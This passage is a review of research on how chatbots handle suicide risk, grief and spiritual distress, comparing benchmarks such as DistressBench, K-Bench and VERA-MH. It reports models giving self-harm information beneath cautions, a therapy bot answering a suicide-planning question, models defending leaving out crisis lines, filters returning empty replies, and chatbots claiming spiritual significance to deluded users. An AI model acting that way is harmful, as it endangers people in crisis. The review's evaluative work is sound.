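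TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that ChatGPT Health was also more likely to suggest less urgent care when patients or their family and friends played down the symptoms. Signs of good coping had a similar effect on most of the models Benson and colleagues tested.

### Six kinds of crisis

A chatbot can include a referral in a reply that is otherwise dangerous. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026) scored whole replies instead of counting referrals. They took about 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets and sorted them into six categories of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, substance misuse or withdrawal, and reckless behaviour) and a seventh category, "no crisis". Five models answered each message three times, and an LLM judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

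| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

All five models look safer in the first column than they are, because 60% of the messages were labelled "no crisis". Messages about suicidal ideation and self-harm made up a quarter of the total but drew about 85% of Grok's harmful replies.

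Grok's harmful replies often began with a caution or a suggestion to contact a professional, but still gave the dangerous information. A test that counted only referrals could have included some of these replies. GPT-4o-mini was rarely harmful, but it had the lowest average score of the five models because it so often answered with a stock apology. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages fell in the middle of the scale.

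GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it scored its own replies, but it evidently didn't favour them much, since it gave itself the lowest average. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. The figures are reliable enough to separate Grok from GPT-5-nano, but not models that differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

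### Older tests

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford published an influential early test, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They listed what good therapy requires and tested both general models and chatbots sold for therapy against that list. In one message, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone planning suicide. Noni, a therapy chatbot, simply answered it. According to ZME Science's *This AI therapy app told a suicidal user how to die*, the therapy chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, and Noni only 40% of the time.

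Another study from 2025, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave seven chatbots a scenario with a suicidal user. Only three supplied a specific phone number. Two of those, Claude and a Character.ai chatbot, took two messages to do so after the user revealed suicidal thoughts. Therapists who read the transcripts criticised the chatbots for not being directive enough and not assessing the risk properly.

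These results are now mainly of historical interest. Transluce found the leading models of 2026 far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, and in the *JMIR* study GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did much better than GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. Indirect requests remain harder for models to handle. Noni missed the significance of the lost job, and many models in 2026 still helped with farewell notes.

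### How often should a chatbot refer?

None of these studies can give the correct referral rate, because nobody has agreed on one. The first-aid guidelines imply that referrals should rise with severity, but they don't set percentages. Benson and colleagues therefore don't treat a higher rate as better. They want clinicians and people with experience of mental illness to help decide when a model should refer and to whom.

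One practical first step would be to have a panel of clinicians read each message and choose the referral they would make, if any. They wouldn't always agree. Four experts who labelled 206 messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues agreed only moderately. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. For many mild messages, the panel's answer would therefore have to be a range, and a model would fail only if its response fell outside that range.

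Even with a perfect answer key, a scripted test would not show how a person would respond to the chatbot's reply. *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* tested counselling chatbots built on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The researchers sent the next message in their script regardless of what the chatbot had replied. A real person might have answered its question, taken offence or stopped writing. DistressBench, which the next section covers, tests whole conversations instead.

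Single messages remain the best way to compare severities, because only the severity changes between them. But a chatbot can score worse on them for asking a question before it refers. If the widow wrote that she wished she had died with her husband, a careful helper might ask whether she was thinking of killing herself, and wait for her answer before referring her to anyone. Benson and colleagues' judge would record that reply as containing no referral.

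## Tests with whole conversations: recognition, questioning and referral

A test of a whole conversation can give a chatbot credit for asking questions before it refers someone. Researchers either write all the user's messages in advance or use a second language model to play a user who can answer questions, change the subject or give up.

Most of the recent tests are benchmarks, sets of tasks with scoring rules for comparing many models. Two from autumn 2026 seem at first to give conflicting results about how good the models are.

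### How DistressBench scores a reply

In October 2026, the American data company Scale AI published a benchmark on suicide and self-harm called *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). *DistressBench* tested 25 models from ten developers on 718 tasks, with user messages written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The tasks cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, loneliness, grief (21 tasks), existential despair (21) and cultural or spiritual crisis (38). In 299 tasks the user sends a single message. In the other 419 the user nearly always sends three, so these conversations are complete but short.

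Each task has its own rubric, a list of 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges then decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score for one conversation is the share of the total weight that the reply earned:

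S = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and ℓ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 tasks, with three attempts at each.

Suppose a clinician had written this (invented) rubric for the widow, and a chatbot replied with sympathy, noticed that she might be suicidal and suggested a grief therapist.

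| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she may be having suicidal thoughts | 15 | Yes |
| Responds to her loss with compassion | 10 | Yes |
| Contains nothing harmful | 10 | Yes |
| Suggests a way to get through the night | 8 | No |
| Gives the 988 number | 15 | No |
| Makes clear that it isn't a clinician | 2 | No |

The reply earns 35 of 60 points, or 58%. The therapist earns nothing, because this rubric asked for 988.

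Three clinicians scored replies to 75 of the tasks to check the judges. The judges agreed with the clinicians (a kappa of 0.73) somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). That supports the individual verdicts, but it doesn't show that a higher total means a better reply. The clinicians also said whether they would send each reply to a real user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for the rest. These opinions varied so much between clinicians that they are weak evidence about whether higher totals mean better replies.

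### What the models did well and badly

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can satisfy the rubrics. But the clinicians wrote those replies with the rubric in front of them, so a therapist in a live chat might not score as high.

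| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Taking practical steps to calm the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

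The models are good at avoiding harm but much less good at helping. The last row, on disclaimers, shows the worst result but matters least. (One sentence in the paper misprints the row's median as 83.3%.) The drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every rubric, whether or not the situation called for one, and the clinicians left these criteria with only about 5% of the total weight. Dropping them raises no model's score by more than 4 points.

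Meta's models took the first three places, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. One of the three judges was also a Meta model. When Rein and colleagues removed that judge to check for favouritism, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 lost no more than models from unrelated companies did. Three completely different judges also put the same five models at the top, in the same order. These checks suggest that the judging was fair, but they couldn't detect an advantage from training, for example if Meta had trained its models on similar conversations from Scale. There is no evidence that it did.

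Length is a more obvious reason for caution about the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. Longer replies to the same task tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.43) because they have more chances to meet a criterion. After adjusting for length, Muse Spark 1.2 falls from first to seventh. This adjustment is probably too severe, because a reply needs space to include a safety plan. But the scoring doesn't account for the fact that someone in distress may read little of a long reply.

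### The recognition-action gap

Rein and colleagues' main finding is about what a model does once it has noticed a crisis. They take the conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognising the distress, and count those in which its final reply missed at least one criterion for crisis resources. The share is the recognition-action gap:

G = P(misses at least one resource criterion | meets every recognition criterion)

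Across all models and attempts, 36,337 conversations showed full recognition. The models missed a resource criterion in 12,824 of these (35.3%). The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

A reply can fall into the gap and still contain a referral, as the invented reply to the widow does when it recommends a therapist. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the models left a third of suicidal users without any referral. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap to see what help the models had offered.

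| In the 200 sampled conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, the model offered no human help at all in about 2% of the conversations in which it fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). It usually failed by making a generic suggestion when the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. That can still be serious, because "Talk to someone you trust" is not enough for a person who has just swallowed pills.

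A language model did the first coding of the sample, and one of the researchers rechecked 20 conversations. Their codes matched in 19 of the 20 on whether there was a route to help, but in only 14 on whether the risk was imminent, so the 8% figure for inadequate help is less reliable than the 5.5% figure. The gap also leaves out about a third of all conversations, in which the model in the conversation missed some of the distress.

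Part of the gap comes from a debatable rule. In tasks with several messages, the judges score only the last reply, on the reasoning that help offered earlier is no use if the chatbot has since dropped it. In 25 of the 120 sampled conversations of this kind, the model had offered a route to human care earlier and didn't repeat it at the end. If the chatbot gave the widow the 988 number two messages ago and she is now talking about her husband's last week in hospital, leaving the number out of the next reply might be tactful. Leaving it out would be a mistake if she had just mentioned a suicide plan.

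### Urgency and the models' own judgement

A good helper does more as the danger grows, and Rein and colleagues think a company would most want a model that does better in more urgent cases. Models' average scores hardly changed with the stage of the crisis. They were 70.5% when the user was thinking about self-harm, 70.0% when planning it, 71.9% when acting on it and 71.3% afterwards. Models could still be doing more in urgent cases, because each task has its own rubric and a clinician may ask for more when someone has a plan. But they fell about equally short of the rubrics at every stage. Severity beyond a mild symptom also had little consistent effect in Benson and colleagues' scripted tests.

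To find out whether models leave out the crisis line because they can't tell a better reply from a worse one, Rein and colleagues went back to criteria that 22 of the models had failed. They showed each model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, without saying which was which, and asked which message was better. Then they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it.

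The models could nearly always identify the reply that met the criterion, but they did not rate it as the better message. These cases made up 85% of the weight the models had lost. When the missing item was a crisis resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out.

Some of this was a matter of style. Models chose the alternative reply 10.4% of the time when a clinician wrote it and 34.0% of the time when another model did. They also tended to prefer longer messages, but still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two were about the same length. A model's later explanation may have little to do with why it wrote the original reply. Still, the experiment suggests that teaching models more facts about crisis services would achieve little. A developer would have to change which reply the model prefers, and would first need clinicians to settle whether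 the model or the rubric was right.

### Questions about risk

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), published a month before DistressBench, gave the models much more time, with conversations of up to 20 turns. A language model played a patient in 200 cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk at all, and revealed any danger gradually. The researchers tested 33 models in a total of 125 configurations, each consisting of a model, a set of instructions and a setting for how long the model reasons before replying.

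Average scores were 99.8 out of 100 for both supportive conversation and clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk. The average for exploring the risk was 79.9, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. These items measure whether the chatbot found out how immediate the danger was, what had happened before, what was making things worse, and what might protect the person. With the widow, the chatbot would need to ask whether she has thought about how she would kill herself, whether she has ever tried to, and who else is in the house.

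A score of 99.8 makes it almost impossible to distinguish good models from bad ones, so I would put more weight on the questioning scores. Those scores are also consistent with an earlier comparison of seven chatbots with human therapists, in which the therapists more often encouraged the client to elaborate, while the chatbots gave more reassurance and advice.

Neither supportive instructions nor longer reasoning reliably helped. The researchers compared models told to act as a warm source of emotional support with the same models told only to be a helpful assistant. With the supportive instructions, the combined score for judgement and exploration rose in 24 pairs and fell in 37. The average change was close to zero, although the weakest model, a small one from IBM, gained 17.9 points. But the instructions didn't tell the models to screen for risk, so an operator who added "ask directly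 about suicide" might do better. Letting models reason for longer improved results in 9 of 30 pairs and worsened them in the other 21.

K-Bench has its own conflicts of interest. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the engineering, and its chief technology officer co-led the study with his wife, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton. After finishing his work on the study, one of the engineers joined OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score. The researchers keep the cases and scoring prompts secret, which prevents developers from training their models on the test but also means that outsiders can't check it.

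### Why the two benchmarks differ

Claude Fable 5 had the best combined risk score in K-Bench but ranked sixteenth of 25 in DistressBench, with 69.4%. Llama 4 Maverick scored about 95 overall in K-Bench but 41.2% in DistressBench. These large differences come mostly from the two benchmarks' different rules.

| | DistressBench | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| User | Fixed messages, usually one or three | Simulated patient, up to 20 turns |
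| Criteria | Written for each task | The same 47 items for every case, where they apply |
| Partly met criterion | No credit | Half credit on most items |
| What counts | The final reply | The whole conversation |
| Step the chatbot never reached | Loses points | Doesn't count |

The last row matters most for referral. Some K-Bench conversations reached the turn limit before the chatbot got to safety planning or a referral. Vowels and colleagues marked those items "not applicable" and left them out of the score. That is fair to a chatbot that was still asking sensible questions about a second danger, but it means a chatbot could score very well without ever referring the patient to anyone.

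Neither K-Bench nor DistressBench is sufficient alone, because a person on a crisis line would be expected both to ask questions and to refer. Suppose one chatbot learns that the widow has a plan, that her husband's medicines are still in the bathroom and that her sister lives ten minutes away, but runs out of time before giving her a number to call. Another pastes 988 and a list of therapists into each reply and asks nothing. The first would score higher on K-Bench, and the second would probably score higher on DistressBench.

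The two do agree that models recognise distress more easily than they act on it. They also agree about urgency, which made little difference in K-Bench, where the average overall score was 96.8 for low-risk cases and 96.4 when danger was imminent.

### VERA-MH

A third benchmark, VERA-MH, scores questioning and referral separately. Spring Health, an American company that sells mental health care, mostly through employers, developed it. The company competes to some extent with free chatbots and has an interest in setting the standard for them. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* promotes the benchmark as the first open-source, clinically grounded standard of its kind. Unlike K-Bench, VERA-MH is open to inspection, and the company took outside comments for 60 days.

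Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works:

1. A language model plays 100 invented users, of whom 90 have some risk of suicide and 10 have none. Each has two conversations with the chatbot.
2. Another model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 short questions, nearly all of them yes or no.
3. The answers produce a rating on five points: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. The worst failure on each point decides the rating.

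The researchers told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many did, apparently out of frustration. A real person might also leave, and a test with a fixed script can't show when that would happen.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested an earlier version of the benchmark against the judgement of six clinicians, all Spring Health employees. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians agreed fairly well with one another (0.77, on a scale like kappa's), and the LLM judge agreed slightly better with their consensus (0.81).

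The clinicians found that the chatbots were much better at detecting risk than at asking about it. A chatbot had missed signs of risk in 1.5% of ratings. In 53.3%, it had failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. By the 988 Lifeline's standard, this check is the most basic step.

Referral was better but still patchy:

- In 15.2% of ratings, the chatbot gave no specific crisis service that was open at all hours.
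- In 11.5%, it didn't deal with whatever might stop the user from seeking help.
- In 10.4%, it failed to encourage the user to contact both a professional and someone they trusted.

The clinicians disagreed about referral more than the overall figure suggests. Their ratings differed 34% of the time on guiding users to human care. Across all five points, the most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings, meaning that one clinician considered a chatbot's conduct best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

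Rein and colleagues cite a later study in which VERA-MH's developers and others tested ten general-purpose models. None scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 94.5% in the DistressBench sample, because under VERA-MH's rules one serious omission can give a whole conversation a low rating. A chatbot that gave the widow the 988 number but never asked what might stop her from calling could get the lowest rating.

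### How realistic are the simulated users?

The simulated users are the weakest part of this research. Spring Health's clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. They also tended to see less suicide risk in a conversation than the researchers had written into it. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' language with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found a good deal of overlap. But the Amanda studies excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients who were in no danger and can't show that the suicidal ones were realistic.

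For this reason Stamatis and Hull (2026), at the chatbot company Slingshot AI, argue for auditing real conversations as well.

None of the three benchmarks covers companion chatbots as people actually use them, but a study of simulated teenagers in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025 did. The researchers presented chatbots with urgent problems, including suicidal thoughts, in the words of an adolescent. Companion chatbots were much less likely than general assistants to respond appropriately or to refer the teenager to help. This fits the drop in referrals that Benson and colleagues saw when they gave models a character to play. The benchmark scores, poor as some of them are, therefore probably overstate how well the products that lonely teenagers use would perform.

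### Chatbots that withdraw

A chatbot can recognise a crisis, give the right helpline number and still make the person feel dismissed. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked for signs of this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. The researchers work at Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation.

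Forty-three American clinicians and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client sent seven messages, and each message revealed one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stressful event, in an order that differed between clients. After each reply, the participant recorded whether the chatbot had named the risk, shown concern, encouraged the client to reach out to others, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

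Over 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite further conversation as the disclosures accumulated, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk factor the client had just mentioned. Judd and colleagues warn that users may take this as dismissal or abandonment, the harm that Ni and Yang described without much evidence. The study provides evidence of the behaviour but not of how users react to it.

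Every message added a risk factor, so the seventh message was both the most worrying and the latest. The model may have issued fewer invitations because the risk increased, or simply because the conversation got longer. Running equally long conversations about moving house would distinguish these explanations. The results also come from one model, released in April 2025, and only one participant judged each reply.

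Other models behave differently. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models in July 2025, and only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking. Sentio didn't treat this as a clear advantage. Continuing might support the user until they can reach a person, but a chatbot that can't keep anyone safe might do better to stop and insist that the user contact a crisis service. The counselling codes forbid abandonment, which favours continuing at least until the user has reached someone else.

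In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of an automatic filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and Anthropic's own app may not behave this way. Agitation triggered the filter more often than danger did. The final message was empty in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating and 11.4% of those about a cultural or spiritual crisis, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty message in just 1.7% of attempts and scored 71.6%, up from 69.4%. The improvement came entirely from answering more often, since Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on the tasks that both versions answered.

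## Chatbots in grief and spiritual distress: tests and chaplains' judgements

A chatbot could pass most of the tests described so far and still respond badly to the rest of the widow's message, which is about a death and a lost habit of prayer. DistressBench includes some tasks on grief and spiritual crisis, but its main findings on referral concern crisis resources. Two other studies from 2026 are closer to her situation. One covers a recent bereavement and the other covers Christian pastoral questions, but neither reports how often the models suggested a priest, a chaplain or a bereavement group.

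### A death three weeks ago

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases. One case, included as a control, was an uncomplicated bereavement three weeks after the death of a spouse, which probably needed no treatment. The researchers wrote each case in three voices (a clinician describing a patient, someone describing a loved one, and the person themselves) and followed it with one of five questions. One question was open, "What would you recommend for me?" The other four asked about medication, therapy, apps, or procedures such as brain stimulation. Each model answered every version three times, giving 1,845 replies about the bereaved spouse.

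In reply to the open question, the models recommended an average of 5.0 interventions for the bereaved spouse, compared with 11.8 across all cases. An "intervention" could be a helpline or a book, so recommending five is more restrained than it sounds.

The models recommended supportive psychotherapy in 54% of replies. That figure appears to combine replies to the open question and the question about therapy, so it probably overstates how often bereaved people would get this suggestion without asking. The models recommended complicated grief therapy, a specialised treatment for grief that doesn't ease, in 27% of replies to the two questions combined but only 6% of replies to the open question. Of the 246 replies that mentioned it, 211 said it wasn't needed now or would make sense only if the grief persisted. This is good advice three weeks after a death, but a simple count of recommendations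 would miss its caution.

Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate each option for the same person from −3 to +3. Supportive psychotherapy averaged +2.8 and "no psychotherapy" +1.8. The models therefore rated no therapy as reasonable for an ordinary mourner, but therapy as better. Trials that offered grief treatment to anyone bereaved found it no better than the passage of time, so rating therapy higher is a mild form of over-referral.

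When asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation app Calm in 84% of replies about the bereaved spouse, compared with 1.1% of replies to the open question. "No" would also have been a good answer to the question about apps. A widow who asks whether there is an app for grief will probably be recommended one, though visiting her sister might help her more.

Across all 19 cases, 95% of replies to patients and their relatives advised consulting a professional. Seventeen of the cases involved a mental health condition, so the figure doesn't show how often the models referred the bereaved spouse to a professional. Flathers and colleagues plan to release every reply, which would make it easy to search the 1,845 about bereavement for mentions of priests, chaplains and support groups.

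### Christian pastoral questions

In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) tested 14 models on 120 scenarios for Fide AI, an institute that evaluates AI for use in matters of faith. Most are about doctrine, but 35 are pastoral scenarios on subjects such as grief, self-harm, abuse and scrupulosity, which is excessive religious guilt. In one example, a user's spouse cites the church's teaching on submission as a reason to stay in a situation where the user feels unsafe. The user asks what the Bible says, but needs help with safety first.

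Each model answered under four sets of instructions, and three LLM judges scored the replies. One of the scores, "escalation appropriateness", covers whether a reply recommended pastoral, clinical, legal, emergency or community support when the situation called for it.

| Instructions to the model | Escalation score | Overall score, pastoral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No special guidance | 85.9 | 85.7 |
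| Guidance, including when to recommend human help | 96.7 | 92.3 |
| Guidance plus the user's preferences or tradition | 95.0 | 91.5 |
| Guidance, preferences and a comparison of Christian views | 92.8 | 88.6 |

The guidance was to recommend human help in cases of danger, abuse or severe distress, so it's hardly surprising that models given it did so more often. But the result is useful to anyone building a religious chatbot, because a few lines of instructions are easy to add. In K-Bench, instructions to be warm and supportive didn't reliably improve how models handled risk. Chao's guidance may have worked better because it specified what to do. Asking for a comparison of Christian views reduced the gain, perhaps because such a comparison does little to help someone who is frightened.

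The judges marked 25 of the 2,198 replies written without guidance, about 1%, as missing a necessary escalation. The total includes replies about the Trinity and infant baptism, which seldom call for a referral, so the failure rate among people who needed help must have been higher.

The escalation score also treats very different referrals alike. A model that sent the widow to a therapist without mentioning her faith might score as well as one that suggested a priest. No human reviewers have yet checked the scores. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different Christian traditions, and they agreed closely on escalation (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this could be expected because one model played all five. These simulated reviewers scored replies about 9 points lower on average than the judges did, so the figures in the table are probably too high.

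### Religious chatbots

Some developers want chatbots to offer spiritual care themselves. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes Karabo, a chatbot based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises belonging to a community. Karabo used a passage from Philippians to encourage one user's Bible reading and one from Corinthians to affirm another user's place in their church. It led a prayer when a third user asked for one.

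Affirming someone's place in their church seems the most promising of these replies, because it could remind a lonely person of people they already know. The Philippians passage would be a poor choice for the widow. It urges anxious people to pray, and she has stopped praying because nobody seemed to be listening.

*Spiritual-LLM* (2025) describes a model inspired by the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. LLM judges, told to act as spiritual counsellors, scored it on "Spiritual Insight", which measures how well a reply draws on a list of key teachings. A chatbot could score well by quoting scripture to a widow without suggesting anyone she might talk to. The score would be more useful alongside a separate one for referral.

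### Religious delusions

A chatbot that speaks confidently about spiritual matters can also reinforce a delusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports of delusional episodes with religious content. In some, the chatbot claimed to mediate between the user and a sacred or mystical dimension. In others, it suggested that the user had accessed a hidden spiritual reality, or that the chatbot itself was a spiritually significant being.

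These reports of individual episodes can't show how common such delusions are. Nor can they show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, worsened an existing one, or was just where a person who was already ill wrote it down. Some mental health professionals have proposed the terms "AI psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis", but these terms aren't evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

Not every unusual spiritual experience should be treated as an illness. In research by Smith and colleagues, one participant described feeling a friend's presence just after the friend was in a serious car crash, and valued the experience. If the widow says she felt her husband in the room last night, a chatbot can ask what that was like for her. If she says the chatbot is carrying his messages, it should tell her plainly that it is a computer program and has no contact with the dead. If she still believes this,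 has stopped sleeping, or thinks she has received an order to do something dangerous, she needs a doctor. A chaplain could still help her understand what the experience means, but shouldn't be the only person she sees.

### Griefbots

A griefbot would make that conversation much harder, because its purpose is to sound like her husband. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) notes that many griefbots only repeat material from a dead person's records. It uses "generative ghost" for a more ambitious system that says new things in character, may change over time, and can carry out tasks with little supervision. Someone could create one before death, as part of planning for it. According to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), the most common example today is the deadbot, or griefbot.

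Research on how people use these systems is at an early stage. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* reports no known earlier study of users' hands-on experience with generative ghosts. *Remember You* (2026) describes people using a deadbot as a private place to express feelings when others expected them to move on. Some used it for unfinished business, and one said, "It felt like she was forgiving me." Another called it a crutch, and many users knew they might come to rely on it too much.

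*Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* starts from the problem that existing grief treatment can be hard to get, slow to arrive and poorly suited to the individual. It cites rates of prolonged grief disorder of 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural or traumatic ones. The first figure is well above the 3 to 4% that Eisma gives for representative samples, so fewer people may need treatment than it suggests. There is still a shortage of therapists, but a simulation of the dead person doesn't replace treatment. None of these four works reports how often griefbots refer users to human help.

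The widow might tell a griefbot that she wishes she had died with her husband. An affectionate answer in his voice about being together again could be very dangerous. Benson and colleagues saw referrals drop when models played characters, which is a reason for concern, although their characters came from Character.AI and didn't imitate a user's dead husband.

If a widow using a griefbot of her husband may be at risk of suicide, it seems safer for the bot to step out of character, say that it is an AI, and ask her directly about suicide. She might be more willing to ring a crisis line if the bot asked her to as her husband than if she saw a banner. But this would use the imitation to influence her when she is most vulnerable, and would strengthen the impression that he is still there to give advice. *Remember You* found that technical failures broke users' immersion and made them reconsider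 what was real, and a deliberate interruption might do the same. It might also feel like losing him again, so a developer should explain during sign-up that the bot may step out of character, and test how bereaved people react.

### How to test referral for spiritual distress

A researcher could build a test for chatbots from the hospital screening questions on spiritual pain, peace and religious practices. The test would cover the six forms of religious and spiritual struggle.

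Suppose the researcher writes messages for each of the six struggles at three levels of severity, with and without a wish to be dead, and words each one in five ways. That makes 180 messages. Some ordinary questions about religion should go in as well, to catch over-referral. Chaplains, clergy from several traditions, clinicians and bereaved people would then decide which referrals were acceptable for each message. Some invented examples:

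| Message | Referrals a panel might accept |
|---|---|
| "Which psalm do people usually read at funerals?" | None |
| "I've stopped praying. Nobody was listening." | A chaplain or trusted clergy, perhaps after a question |
| "My pastor says Dad died because of my sins." | A chaplain or counsellor from outside that church |
| "I'm an atheist and nothing means anything since she died." | A counsellor, or a chaplain who works with nonbelievers |
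| "God has left me and I want to be dead." | A question about suicide and a crisis line now, a chaplain later |

The under-referral rate would be the share of messages needing a referral that got no acceptable one, and the over-referral rate would be the share of messages not needing a referral that got one. The two rates need to be kept separate because a chatbot that recommended a chaplain to everyone would have a low under-referral rate but would annoy people who didn't need a referral.

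Each conversation should run for at least three turns, so that a chatbot isn't penalised for asking a question first. In one version, the user would turn down the first suggestion by saying, "I don't want to see a priest." The researcher should also check that any named service exists and is open to the user. Running the same messages through a general assistant, a religious chatbot and a griefbot, all built on the same model, would show how much the product changes the result.

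The panel's judgement should override a screening threshold, such as 3 out of 10 for spiritual pain, because Kestenbaum and colleagues give no error rates for their thresholds.

### What the Delphi panel agreed on

There are more published opinions from chaplains about AI than measurements of chatbots' spiritual care. Winiger and colleagues ran a two-round study using the Delphi method, which was also used to develop the mental health first aid guidelines. The panel consisted of chaplains, heads of chaplaincy departments, academics, and specialists in AI or in the ethics and theology of technology. Of 149 people invited, 102 completed the first round in 2025 and 83 completed the second, which ended in January 2026. Panellists rated statements on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

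| Statement or topic | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI can currently assist with administrative and routine tasks | 95.1% |
| AI can currently assist with direct patient engagement | 42.1% |
| AI will in future be able to assist with direct patient engagement | 62.5% |
| There should be a limit on AI's role in ethical and moral decisions | 96.3% |
| AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals | 86.8% |
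| AI should only be a support tool, with final responsibility resting with a human | 94.9% |
| AI may provide care independently for simple or routine tasks | 71.4% |

The 42.1% is an estimate of what AI can do, and someone who thinks a chatbot can comfort a patient may still believe it shouldn't. At least 47 of the 83 panellists must have agreed with both of the last two rows, although these look contradictory. They may have had in mind an AI that handles simple tasks alone while a chaplain remains answerable for the result. No chaplain is answerable for the widow's chatbot, so it doesn't fit that arrangement unless it can connect her to one.

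The study's panellists considered whether AI-provided spiritual care should always involve or connect back to a human caregiver, and nearly all wanted a human to hold final responsibility. But the study did not cover the practical details of human supervision, and its main results include no threshold for when a chatbot should refer someone to a human.

Panellists ranked improved screening and triage as the top benefit, but this is only weak support for using AI to decide who needs a chaplain. Screening and triage scored 108 points to 107 for better documentation, and fewer panellists put it in their top five (31, against 38). They ranked loss of human connection as the top risk. Overall, 45.8% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 14.5% thought the reverse, and the rest considered them about equal or weren't sure.

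The panel agreed more about limits than about the reasons for them. While 86.8% wanted to keep AI from performing sacraments or leading rituals, the panel didn't reach consensus that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. A developer can adopt the limit without settling the theological question. Karabo's guided prayer might already break this limit, depending on whether a short prayer at a user's request counts as a ritual.

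All 82 panellists who rated the statement agreed that AI in spiritual care must be based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. The study surveyed no patients and measured no outcomes, so it can't provide that evidence. Most panellists came from North America or Europe, few belonged to non-Christian religions, and three of the researchers were on the panel. Seeing the group's answers may also have encouraged panellists to conform; agreement that AI might one day take over some tasks rose from 53.9% to 80% between rounds.

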